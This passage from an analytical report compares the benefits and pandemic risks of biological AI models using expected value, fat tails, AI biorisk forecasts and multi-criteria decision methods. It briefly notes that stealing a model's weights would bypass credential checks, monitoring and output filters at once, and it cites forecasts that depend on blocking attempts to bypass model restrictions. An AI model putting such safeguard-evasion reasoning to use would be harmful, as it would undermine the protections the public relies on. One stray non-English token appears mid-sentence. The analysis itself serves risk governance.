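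The gain-of-function case mostly supports this claim. Gryphon's two sides didn't match because numbers were missing, not because there was no common unit. The experiments it found most clearly useful help make seasonal flu vaccines. According to the board's draft, influenza kills up to 500,000 people a year, so in principle one could express the benefit of those experiments as the share of these deaths they prevent. The harm from a laboratory accident with a flu virus would also consist largely of flu deaths. With better data on accidents and a forecast of what the vaccines would achieve, Gryphon could have measured both sides in deaths. The working group said it would have appreciated attempts to quantify the benefits, though it accepted that the assessment may have been the best anyone could do at the time.

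A reviewer of a vaccine-design model should therefore be slow to conclude that its risks and benefits can't be measured on one scale. Comparing them is usually difficult because the reviewer lacks a forecast, not because they have no common unit. Forecasting is hard, and harder still when pandemics are rare but enormous.

Counting lives gives benefits and harms a common unit, but it understates the harm of a pandemic unless the reviewer adds illness and economic damage. A model's benefits can also include knowledge or early warning, which reach patients only through several further steps. At the January meeting, John Kadvany, a consultant on decision science, suggested looking at near-term benefits to science instead. Those are easier to observe, but using them would give up the common unit.

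A count of lives also leaves out a moral difference. A funder whose model helps cause a pandemic has contributed to those deaths, while a funder who turns down a vaccine model has failed to prevent some. NSABB's draft lists "not causing harm" as a separate value from promoting good outcomes. Someone who gives that value extra weight could accept every estimate and still reject a model that saves slightly more people than it kills. This is a reason to weight harms and benefits differently, but both can still be measured in lives.

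Farm and environmental gains do differ in kind from pandemic harms, though less sharply than claimed. Growing more maize in a hungry region prevents some deaths, and a reviewer could estimate how many, whereas growing more maize for biofuel prevents hardly any.

### The exchange rate behind every choice

Some reviewers would rather not put a price on a life. The standard reply is that they can't avoid it, because every decision to approve or reject a model implies a price.

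Suppose a funder approves crop model A, which would yield 100,000 extra tonnes of maize over its lifetime and cause two deaths on average by slightly raising the chance of an outbreak. The funder has thereby treated a death as no worse than losing 50,000 tonnes. It then rejects two other crop models, each of which would yield 90,000 extra tonnes and cause one death on average, so it has also treated a death as at least as bad as losing 90,000 tonnes. These judgments conflict. If the funder had rejected A and approved the other two, farmers would have gained 180,000 tonnes instead of 100,000, with the same average number of deaths.

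An explicit exchange rate between tonnes and deaths would have prevented this. At $200 a tonne and $13.7 million a death, one death is equivalent to 68,500 tonnes. Model A fails because it would need 137,000 tonnes to offset its two deaths, while the other two models pass. A funder could choose a different rate, but at any fixed rate, a funder that approved A would have to approve the other two as well.

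The argument is good at exposing inconsistency, but a single decision reveals only a limit on the rate, such as "no more than 50,000 tonnes". The argument also doesn't show that a correct rate exists. If two options are incomparable or on a par, a funder can choose one without judging it to be better, so the choice reveals nothing about their relative value. A funder may also turn down a model for reasons other than the size of its harms and gains. It might have rejected the two later models because the outbreak would most likely start in a country that would get none of the maize.

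### Who gains and who bears the risk

An exchange rate between benefits and harms makes most sense when the same person bears the harm and gets the benefit, as when a patient accepts a small risk of death from surgery for the sake of better health. A funder who approves a risky model puts some people at risk to benefit others, and most of the people affected have never heard of the model.

Several speakers raised this problem at the board's January meeting. Eubank noted that a pandemic threatens the whole world, while the research may benefit only part of it. Charo said that funders' decisions can affect people who have no say in them, and that decision makers owe those people extra concern, or at least extra precautions. Charo also mentioned strict liability, a legal rule that makes whoever causes a harm pay for it even if they were not negligent. This would force decision makers to count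 all the costs. It would do less for a pandemic than for most accidents, because the damage could exceed everything a laboratory or company owns. Compensation funds, which Charo also suggested, would have the same limit unless governments paid into them.

A total hides how wealth affects the risk. Rocco Casagrande, who led Gryphon's assessment, pointed out that resistance to antiviral drugs would make a flu virus more damaging only in developed countries with large stockpiles of those drugs. A calculation of added harm would therefore assign most of it to rich countries, even though poorer countries, which have no stockpiles, would face the same outbreak with less protection.

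NSABB's draft calls for a fair distribution of risks and benefits on a global scale, and the ethical analysis that the philosopher Michael Selgelid wrote for the board also includes fairness among its principles. The draft acknowledges that getting consent from every member of the public is probably impracticable, and suggests representative decision-making and public accountability instead. These work reasonably well within one country but much less well for a pandemic, because people elsewhere can't vote out a US agency, let alone a private foundation.

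But requiring everyone's consent would go too far, because people who would die without a new vaccine haven't consented to its rejection either. Lack of consent can't decide the matter by itself, but it does give funders a reason to prefer options in which the same people gain and bear the risk. A vaccine against a disease that threatens everyone can come close to this if its developers agree to share it widely. A crop model doesn't come close if it benefits farmers in one region while adding to everyone's pandemic risk, even if its total benefit is just as large.

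A total in money or life-years doesn't show who gains and who is harmed. A reviewer can add two short lists to the assessment, one of the people who would gain from the model and one of those who would be most exposed if it were misused. If the lists barely overlap, the funder could ask for a plan to share the benefits before approving the model, or demand stronger safeguards than the total alone would justify.

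## Expected value when the worst outcome is rare and very large

When a model's main benefit and main harm are both counted in lives, a reviewer can replace the scores with probabilities and outcomes. To find an option's expected value, the reviewer multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the probability that the model leads to a pandemic.

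### The break-even probability

Suppose the vaccine-design model has a 20% chance of saving 5,000 lives a year for five years, and otherwise saves nobody. If it works, it saves 25,000 people, so its expected benefit is 0.2 × 25,000 = 5,000 lives. Suppose also that the only serious harm is a pandemic that kills 10 million people. If the model adds a probability *p* of that pandemic, the expected harm is *p* × 10 million deaths. Harm equals benefit when

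*p* = 5,000 / 10,000,000 = 1 in 2,000.

For a model that saves 5,000 lives, the break-even probability of causing a pandemic that kills 100 million people is 1 in 20,000. If the model adds more risk than that, it causes more deaths than it prevents on average.

A reviewer who uses this method doesn't need to know *p* exactly, only whether it is above or below the threshold. If every plausible estimate falls on the same side, the reviewer doesn't need a more precise one.

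The break-even probability of 1 in 2,000 covers the whole time that the model adds risk, which may be longer than the time it brings benefits. Spread over five years, it is about 1 in 10,000 a year. But if a newer model replaces this one after five years and the published weights, which don't expire, add risk for twenty years in total, the break-even probability is only 1 in 40,000 a year.

The same calculation can compare two ways of releasing a model. Suppose managed access would save 4,000 of the 5,000 expected lives. Open release would save only 1,000 more, so it is the worse choice if it adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of the pandemic that kills 10 million people. This can be true even if the model's total expected benefits outweigh its total expected harm.

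So far we have assumed a pandemic of fixed size. Suppose instead that it has a 99% chance of killing 10 million people and a 1% chance of killing a billion. The mean death toll is then 9.9 million + 10 million = 19.9 million, and the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 4,000. The larger pandemic is an unlikely version of an already unlikely event, but it roughly doubles the expected harm, so a reviewer who considered only the most likely pandemic would miss about half of that harm.

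### Estimates of the risk from AI

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organization GovAI, is one of the few attempts to turn AI test results into a yearly number of deaths. It covers epidemics started deliberately by one person or a group of up to five. Righetti multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share of them who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try, the share of attempts that would become epidemics, and the number of people an epidemic would kill. The inputs come from past cases, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

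Righetti estimates the current chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. The estimate rises to 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning, and nobody adds safeguards. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% interval of 1,200 to 305,000 around the higher figure. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave slightly lower medians, with 8,000 expected deaths a year after the AI advance.

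The figure of 14,000 deaths a year is the median of Righetti's simulated results, but an expected-value calculation uses the average, which is much higher when results are this skewed. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, a common choice for quantities that span several powers of ten, the average is about 58,000 deaths a year, four times the median.

Larger surveys have covered epidemics from any human cause, including laboratory accidents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then revised it for thirteen hypothetical advances in language models. The experts' median estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI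 could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25% without new safeguards. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their weights private and blocked attempts to bypass their models' restrictions, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders. Keeping weights private would be a big change for many developers of biological AI models.

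In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a newer survey of 77 forecasters, linked to the laboratory trial with 153 novices described earlier. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% among those who answered a second time after learning that language models hadn't significantly helped the novices.

| Forecasters | Event | Starting estimate, per year | Estimate if AI improves as described |
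|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker or tiny group, over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Experts in the 2025 survey | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues' forecasters | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3%, then 0.2% | 0.7% if AI makes novices five times as successful in the laboratory |

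The medians are close, but individual forecasts vary widely. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Forecasters have also both underestimated and overestimated AI. Most participants in the 2025 survey didn't expect AI to match the top virologists on the written test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Parry and colleagues' median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to finish the core laboratory tasks, but only 5% did.

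Forecasts are much higher when the question is worded differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts gave at least a 10% chance over five years to catastrophic harm in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, but a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died. In late 2025, the consensus on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was a 7% chance that bioengineering would cause a major outbreak before 2030, and that question included outbreaks in animals and plants. A reviewer who uses one of these probabilities also has to use the definition it was based on.

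Some researchers doubt that the evidence supports any figure. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) called the existing studies nascent and often speculative, and wanted researchers to study the whole chain from an idea to an outbreak. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) set out to do this in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Their formula, much like Righetti's, calculates expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. They produced an illustrative dollar figure for cyberattacks, but found the evidence for biology too limited and left the number of attempts and the harm per success blank.

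### From all of AI to one model

These forecasts are mostly about general language models, and they cover the whole field. A reviewer needs to estimate the risk that one biological AI model would add.

One way to apply these estimates to a single model is to calculate what share of the total increase in expected deaths it would have to cause to cancel out the lives it saves. In Righetti's main scenario, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. The vaccine-design model saves 1,000 expected lives a year, so it breaks even if it causes 1/12 of that increase. Righetti's most dangerous scenario, in which AI or other tools also help to identify viruses that could cause an epidemic, is closer to what a biological model might do. It adds another 36,000 expected deaths a year, and the model breaks even if it causes 1/36 of those. Using averages instead of medians lowers the break-even share in the main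 scenario from 1/12 to about 1/50.

Nobody can measure the share of pandemic risk that a single model contributes, but a biologist can give a useful opinion on whether a proposed model would be among the dozen, or the fifty, developments that contribute most. Most models clearly would not be in either group.

These judgments also need frequent revision. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) described using protein design models to design replicating viruses as far beyond what existing tools could do. Later that year, another team made the AI-written viruses described earlier, which infect only bacteria. These viruses are much simpler than most human pathogens, but a probability estimate that relied on the National Academies' assessment would have needed review within months.

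### The dispute over laboratory escapes

In 2014 and 2015, scientists starting from the same records estimated the probability of accidents, and their estimates differed by a factor of millions. The probability of an attack should be even harder to estimate, because accidents at least leave records.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, used US reports of four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak, which gave a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. They then assumed that a flu pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. Their result was 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work. (The paper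 gives 2 million as the lowest death toll, but its own inputs make it about 17 million, and the 2,000 expected deaths only fit the larger figure.)

Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam had done some of the experiments in question. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) pointed out that none of the four infections involved a virus, and he put the rate at less than 1 in 70,000 per worker per year. He then lowered the risk further to account for each of the laboratory's precautions and the nature of the virus. He estimated that with ten workers, an infection would spread to anyone else less than once in 33 billion years.

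Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, disputed almost every step:

| Reason for lowering the risk | Fouchier divides the risk by | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 | The accident records already include many vaccinated workers |
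| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The records partly include this too, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| Less virus shed by a vaccinated and treated worker | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, if the drugs and vaccine work at all |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data support the number, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| A virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The experiments were supposed to show what could spread in people |

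Together, the six adjustments lower the risk by a factor of almost three million. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had exact figures for the individual safety measures, but he considered the chosen figures conservative.

The biggest problem is that multiplying the factors assumes the safeguards fail independently. Antiviral drugs and quarantine, which are supposed to reduce the risk 500-fold together, help only if someone notices the exposure. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, together they reduce the risk only about tenfold, however well they work the rest of the time. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless. The first laboratory's safeguards did not protect the people who received it. A reviewer should look for the same weakness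 in any estimate that multiplies the effects of an AI model's safeguards, since a user who steals the weights bypasses the credential checks, monitoring and output filters all at once.

Fouchier's starting rate could also be too low. If an event hasn't happened in *n* years of records, its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n* when *n* is large, the top of a 95% confidence interval. Zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years would therefore be compatible with a rate of 0.15% a year, not far below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby used. Short records leave much more uncertainty. Five years without an AI-assisted epidemic would rule out only annual chances above about 45%.

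Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time*, estimated the chance of an escape that becomes a pandemic at 3 in 100,000. On Fouchier's estimate, the research would be worth doing if it saved one life every 25 years, even if a pandemic would kill 1.4 billion people. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, it would have to save at least 2,000 lives a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby are more convincing about Fouchier's method, though the top of their own range is 700 times the bottom.

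### Fat tails

The 1% chance of a billion deaths in the first example is invented. Historical epidemics give some idea of how heavy a real tail might be.

Some quantities, such as human height, have thin tails, so extreme cases barely affect the average. Others have fat tails, which means very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A common form is the power law, in which the chance that a pandemic kills more than *x* people is (*m*/*x*)^α. Here *m* is the number of deaths in the smallest pandemic, and α measures how quickly large pandemics become rare. If α is 1, making *x* ten times as large cuts the chance to a tenth.

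The table below applies this to pandemics that kill between 1 million people and everyone alive, about 8 billion. The last column uses the vaccine-design model's 5,000 expected lives.

| α | Median deaths | Chance of over 100 million deaths | Mean deaths | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 million | 1 in 10,000 | 2 million | 1 in 400 |
| 1 | 2 million | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 1 in 2,000 |
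| 0.5 | 4 million | 1 in 10 | 178 million | 1 in 36,000 |

The typical pandemic is nearly the same in all three rows, but the mean rises almost ninetyfold. Someone who had seen only a few pandemics would struggle to tell which row applied.

In *Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics*, Marani and colleagues (2021) studied records going back to 1600 and found that the frequency of epidemics falls slowly as their intensity increases, roughly following a power law. They put the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at about 2% a year. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) examined 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years and estimated a tail exponent (α) below 1, which would make the mean death toll infinite if deaths had no upper limit. The size of the world's population limits deaths and makes the mean finite, but Cirillo and Taleb warn that the average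 of past death tolls is still a poor guide to it, because the largest events dominate the mean and may not have happened yet.

Most of these epidemics happened before modern vaccines and antibiotics, and records of ancient death tolls are unreliable, so the tail may be thinner today. A deliberate release could also kill more or fewer people than a natural outbreak. But Righetti's 90% interval for deaths in an epidemic stops at 10 million, which leaves about a 5% chance of a higher toll. In the table, an α of 1 gives a 10% chance of more than 10 million deaths and a 1% chance of more than 100 million. A heavier tail would raise Righetti's expected deaths even if the chance of an attack stayed the same.

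### Weitzman's dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that a fat tail can make a cost-benefit calculation break down. He asked how much a society should give up today to be sure of having one more unit of consumption in the future. That unit is worth more if the future is poorer. In a standard model, its worth is *c*^(−η), where *c* is future consumption and η measures aversion to risk. With η at 2, a unit is worth four times as much if consumption halves and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth.

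The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is its average value across all possible futures, weighted by their probability. If the probability of very bad futures shrinks more slowly than the value of the extra unit grows, the average is infinite, and society should give up almost anything for a little protection. This result, called the dismal theorem, requires a fat-tailed distribution, a value for the extra unit that rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and no limit on how bad outcomes can get. Weitzman thought the fat tail was hard to avoid because people have to infer the chance of extreme events from limited data, and uncertainty about the spread of outcomes fattens the tail. Setting a minimum level of consumption makes the average finite, but the result then depends on the minimum chosen.

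In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), William Nordhaus replied that these conditions hold only in special cases. He objected particularly to the condition that consumption near zero has unlimited value, since it implies that society should pay an unlimited amount to avoid even a minute chance of extinction. Societies don't behave that way about asteroids, for example. He also argued that people can often learn that a disaster is approaching and act in time.

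The theorem doesn't apply to a plain count of deaths. The count can't exceed the world's population and weights every death equally, so the expected harm is always finite. The problem returns if a reviewer also counts the people who would never be born after an extinction. Their number has no agreed limit, so the answer depends on where the reviewer stops counting, much as Weitzman's depends on the floor. Nordhaus's point about learning is weaker for pandemics than for climate change. Health authorities have weeks or months to respond to an outbreak instead of decades, and developers can't recall weights they have already published.

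### When tiny probabilities decide everything

Even finite losses can make a decision depend on probabilities that nobody can check. If the worst outcome is the death of everyone alive, the vaccine-design model's break-even probability is 1 in 1.6 million. If the reviewer also counts a thousand future people for each person alive today, it is about 1 in 1.6 billion. No expert can tell a chance of one in a billion from one in ten billion. A critic could therefore block almost any model by describing a conceivable way it might cause extinction, and its developers could reverse that decision by describing a conceivable way it might prevent extinction.

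If a reviewer ignores probabilities below some cutoff, the cutoff has to apply to the whole portfolio of models, not to each model separately. With a cutoff of one in a million, a funder could approve a thousand models that each add a risk of 1 in 2 million. Every model would fall below the cutoff, but together they would add a risk of about 1 in 2,000.

It seems better to ask what supports the probability. A 0.3% forecast from dozens of forecasters, with a described route to the catastrophe and partial precedents, deserves more weight than a one-in-a-billion chance that nobody can rule out. This stops people from winning an argument just by imagining a bigger catastrophe, although in principle a large enough loss can still outweigh any discount for weak support.

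The objection is also weaker for pandemics because the risk from the whole field isn't tiny. The median forecasts of 0.2% to 0.3% a year amount to a 2% to 3% chance over a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey about catastrophes, from any AI-related cause, that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. The probabilities become very small mainly when someone divides the total among individual models.

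Risk from laboratories accumulates in the same way. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) notes that the risk from one facility in one year is low but grows across years and facilities. It also notes that 14 laboratories were working on modified bird flu viruses in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, 14 laboratories would together have a 1% to 13% chance of starting a pandemic within ten years.

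When a funder approves many models, the benefits add up along with the risks, so accumulation alone doesn't make a portfolio fail an expected-value test. Suppose a funder approves 100 models like the vaccine-design model, each adding a 1 in 4,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. On average, the models would save 500,000 people and cause 250,000 deaths, so the portfolio passes easily. It also has about a 2.5% chance of causing a pandemic. A funder who finds that unacceptable is relying on something besides expected value, perhaps a precautionary rule that gives extra weight to the worst case.

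### The risk a model removes

The calculations so far include only the pandemics a model might cause, but a vaccine-design model should also make other pandemics less deadly. Vaccine researchers told the National Academies that AI had sped up their design of coronavirus proteins, although they still needed extensive laboratory screening.

Estimates of the harm from AI often leave out the help it gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues estimated that AI adds $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cyberattacks, assuming that it doesn't help defenders at all. When they tested that assumption, they found that the added harm would fall to $43.1 billion if AI-assisted defence prevented half of the extra harm from the most common kinds of attack. They consider it necessary to model the defensive side.

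For pandemics, the missing term could be large. Fouchier notes that natural flu pandemics have occurred roughly every 30 years over the last century. Suppose that the average one kills 10 million people, and that the vaccine-design model, if it works, would cut deaths by 1% in any pandemic over the next five years. At that rate, there is a 1 in 6 chance of a pandemic in that time, and there is a 20% chance that the model works, so the expected benefit is about 3,300 lives. If the original 5,000 didn't already include them, the total is 8,300, and the break-even probability rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,200.

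Defence also makes the result less sensitive to the tail. When a model makes pandemics more likely but less deadly, a larger death toll raises both its expected benefit and its expected harm. With α at 0.5 and a mean of 178 million deaths, the break-even probability was 1 in 36,000. If natural pandemics have the same heavy tail, the model's 1% cut saves far more people, and the break-even probability rises to about 1 in 2,800.

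This holds only if the defence would work in the worst pandemics, which is doubtful. An attacker might choose a pathogen that existing vaccines don't stop, and a very severe outbreak could close the factories that make new ones. The 1% is also easy to inflate. A developer could claim 5% instead, with no new evidence, and add another 13,000 expected lives. The reviewer should ask which vaccine would arrive sooner, by how many weeks, and who would manufacture it during an outbreak.

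## Methods that keep the criteria separate

An expected-value calculation in lives leaves out maize yields, cleaner rivers and the cost of running a secure service. Some reviewers also won't trust any estimate of pandemic risk enough to multiply by it. Decision analysts have methods that keep each criterion in its own unit for as long as possible, and some of these methods never add the criteria up.

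### Multi-criteria decision analysis

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the theory of multi-criteria decision analysis in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The reviewer starts with objectives, such as saving lives, and chooses a measure for each, such as deaths prevented. A value function converts each measure to a score from 0, for the worst level under consideration, to 1, for the best. Each criterion also gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The total value of an option *a* is

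*V*(*a*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*v*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*a*)

where *v*₁(*a*) is the option's score on the first criterion and *w*₁ is that criterion's weight.

A value function can be curved. Suppose a model could bring a vaccine forward by up to 12 months, and the reviewer thinks the first four months are worth as much as the other eight. A four-month gain then scores 0.5.

The sum is valid only if the criteria are preferentially independent, meaning the trade-off between any two of them doesn't depend on the levels of the others. With only two criteria, the sum needs an extra consistency condition. Suppose the criteria are people protected, months saved and cost. A funder might pay $1 million to get a vaccine a month sooner if it protects a million people, but nothing if it protects nobody. The trade-off between time and money then depends on the number of people protected, so the sum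 will be misleading. One remedy is to merge people and months into a single measure, such as deaths prevented.

Adding up uncertain outcomes requires a stronger condition, that preferences depend only on the chance of each outcome and not on which outcomes occur together. Two imaginary coin tosses show the不同 difference. In the first, heads brings both a new vaccine and a pandemic, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings only the vaccine and tails only the pandemic. Each event has a one-half chance in both tosses, so a sum rates them equally. Most people would prefer the first, because a vaccine is worth most during a pandemic. In the *Benefit-risk methodology project Work package 4 report* (2012), the European Medicines Agency's project team judged the additive form suitable for most drug approvals. It is less obviously suitable for an AI model that might both cause pandemics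 and help to end them, unless the reviewer measures both effects as one total of deaths.

### Swing weights

Reviewers often set weights by asking how important each criterion is. But they can't meaningfully say how important health is without knowing how much health is at stake.

Suppose a funder decides that health is three times as important as crops, and gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Model A would prevent 80 deaths and add 200,000 tonnes of maize. Model B would prevent 40 deaths and add 900,000 tonnes. The scales run from 0 to 100 deaths prevented and from 0 to 1 million tonnes, with straight-line value functions. A wins. Then a third team proposes a model that would prevent 1,000 deaths, so the funder stretches the health scale to fit it and keeps the same weights. Now B beats A, though nothing about either model has changed:

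| Health scale | Weights for health and maize | A's total | B's total | Tonnes equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 deaths | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 30,000 |
| 0 to 1,000 deaths, old weights | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 3,000 |
| 0 to 1,000 deaths, swing weights | 0.97 and 0.03 | 0.084 | 0.068 | 30,000 |

The last column shows that by stretching the scale, the funder unintentionally cut the value of preventing a death to a tenth of what it was.

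To set swing weights, the funder imagines a model at the worst level on every criterion and picks the one criterion it would most like to move from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points. If the funder picks the first 100 deaths, and thinks a million tonnes of maize is worth a third as much, the maize swing gets 33 points, and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. When the health scale grows to 1,000 deaths, the health swing is worth ten times as much, so its weight has to rise too. Raising the weight restores the original exchange rate, and A ranks first again.

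### Dominated options and the frontier

A reviewer can often eliminate some options before setting any weights. The table gives invented figures for five ways of handling the vaccine-design model:

| Plan | Expected lives saved | Added chance of a pandemic, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Open release, all data | 5,000 | 400 |
| Managed access, all data | 4,000 | 80 |
| Open release, filtered data | 2,000 | 100 |
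| Managed access, filtered data | 1,800 | 20 |
| Don't build the model | 0 | 0 |

Managed access with all the data dominates open release with filtered data because it saves more lives at less risk. No weighting of these two criteria could make the filtered open release the best choice. This check works even with ordinal scores, which only rank the options.

A dominated option can become worth considering again if the reviewer adds a criterion. Managed access costs money to run, so if the reviewer includes cost, the filtered open model is better on one criterion and no longer dominated. The reviewer should also be wary of small margins, since nobody can reliably tell a risk of 80 in a million from one of 100 in a million.

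The other four plans form the frontier, where a gain on one criterion means a loss on the other. Going from no model to managed access with filtered data saves 90 lives for each extra one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic. Adding the sensitive data saves another 37 lives for each further one in a million, and then releasing the model openly saves only 3 for each one in a million it adds. If the pandemic would kill 10 million people, each one-in-a-million chance amounts to 10 expected deaths, so a funder who counts all deaths equally would add the sensitive data but not release the model openly. The funder doesn't need an exact exchange rate, because any rate between about 3 and 37 lives per one-in-a-million chance leads to managed access with all the data.

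### Searching the weights

When there are more criteria, a computer can do something similar by trying thousands of sets of weights and counting how often each option ranks first. This method, called stochastic multi-criteria acceptability analysis, can also vary the scores within their margins of error.

If every split of the weights between lives and risk is equally likely, managed access with all the data wins for 55% of the weights, open release with all the data for 20%, managed access with filtered data for 13%, and not building the model for 12%. These percentages depend on the ranges, as the importance weights did, so they aren't the chances that each plan is right. For example, if the risk scale runs to 4,000 in a million instead of 400, open release wins for 71% of the weights. The reviewers should therefore search only weights that someone could reasonably defend. If everyone accepts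 a rate between 5 and 30 lives for a one-in-a-million chance, managed access with all the data always wins, and the reviewers don't need to agree on the exact rate.

A weight search can also miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose a sixth plan, managed access with half of the sensitive data, saves 2,500 lives and adds a risk of 55 in a million. No other plan dominates it, but whatever weights are used in a linear sum, one of its neighbours on the frontier scores higher. A reviewer who looks only at the winners would never see this plan, so it helps to list the whole frontier first.

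In the European Medicines Agency's project, the software varied one weight at a time from 0 to 100 and checked whether a different option ranked first. A red bar marked a weight that could change the result if it moved by less than 5 points, yellow meant 5 to 15 points, and green meant more than 15. The bars are easy to read, but testing one weight at a time can miss cases in which two small changes together would change the result.

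### Outranking

Outranking methods compare options in pairs. The French mathematician Bernard Roy developed the first, ELECTRE, in the 1960s. In a simple version, one option outranks another if the criteria on which it is at least as good have enough combined weight and it isn't drastically worse on any criterion. Each weight sets how much a criterion counts toward that total, so the weights don't set an exchange rate between units such as lives and tonnes.

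Suppose a reviewer compares open release and managed access, both with all the data, on lives saved, pandemic risk, running cost and ease of use for other scientists. Each criterion has one vote, and an option needs three votes to outrank another. The reviewer also sets a veto: an option can't outrank another if it carries a chance of a pandemic more than 100 in a million higher. Open release wins every vote except the one on risk, but its chance of a pandemic is 320 in a million higher, so it doesn't outrank managed access. Managed access has only one vote, so it doesn't outrank open release either.

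Some reviewers will find that unhelpful, but it is a fair result if they believe some options can't be ranked. A more serious problem is that the votes can form a cycle. With three criteria and a two-thirds majority, A can outrank B, B can outrank C, and C can outrank A. The number of votes required and the level of the veto are also judgments, and they can decide the outcome as much as the weights in a weighted sum can.

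### Sandia's funding toolkit

In 2016, Jones and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, applied some of these methods to dual-use biology. They wanted to give funders the comparison of risks and benefits that the gain-of-function assessment had lacked. Their Risk-Informed Funding Toolkit evaluates a set of proposals together and recommends which projects and safeguards to fund.

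The user enters each project's cost and laboratory, its score for every type of benefit and risk, and a list of safeguards with their prices and effects. All risk scores have to use the same scale, and so do all benefit scores, but the two scales can differ. The user also enters the agency's budget, the highest acceptable risk for a single project, and how much each laboratory would spend on safeguards. The scores can come from experts or from other Sandia software that multiplies likelihood by consequence, so they may have the problems of multiplying ordinal scores.

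Two optimization models use these inputs. The first treats each benefit and risk as a separate objective and uses a genetic algorithm to look for the frontier. The algorithm starts with a population of funding plans, combines and randomly alters them, and keeps those that do well on at least some objectives. The user can then filter the results, for example by hiding every plan with a biosafety risk above 3. Nobody has to decide in advance how much benefit makes up for a given risk. The second model applies weights and recommends a single plan. Users enter each criterion's "importance" on its input screen as a number from 0 to 1, which encourages the mistake that swing weights are meant to prevent.

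In the test case, an imaginary agency has $7 million for work on three viruses: two bird flu strains, H5N1 and H7N9, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which causes lung infections. Each project could take place in a "typical" laboratory, a small one in a developing country, or in a large "advanced" one in an industrialized country. Experts scored the benefits from 1 to 3. The risks are for the project before any new safeguards:

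| Virus and laboratory | Cost, $ million | Benefit for treatments | Benefit for diagnostic tests | Risk of inhalation | Risk of release | Risk of losing the virus to theft or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1, advanced | 2.00 | 3 | 3 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| H5N1, typical | 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| H7N9, advanced | 1.50 | 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| H7N9, typical | 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
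| RSV, advanced | 1.00 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
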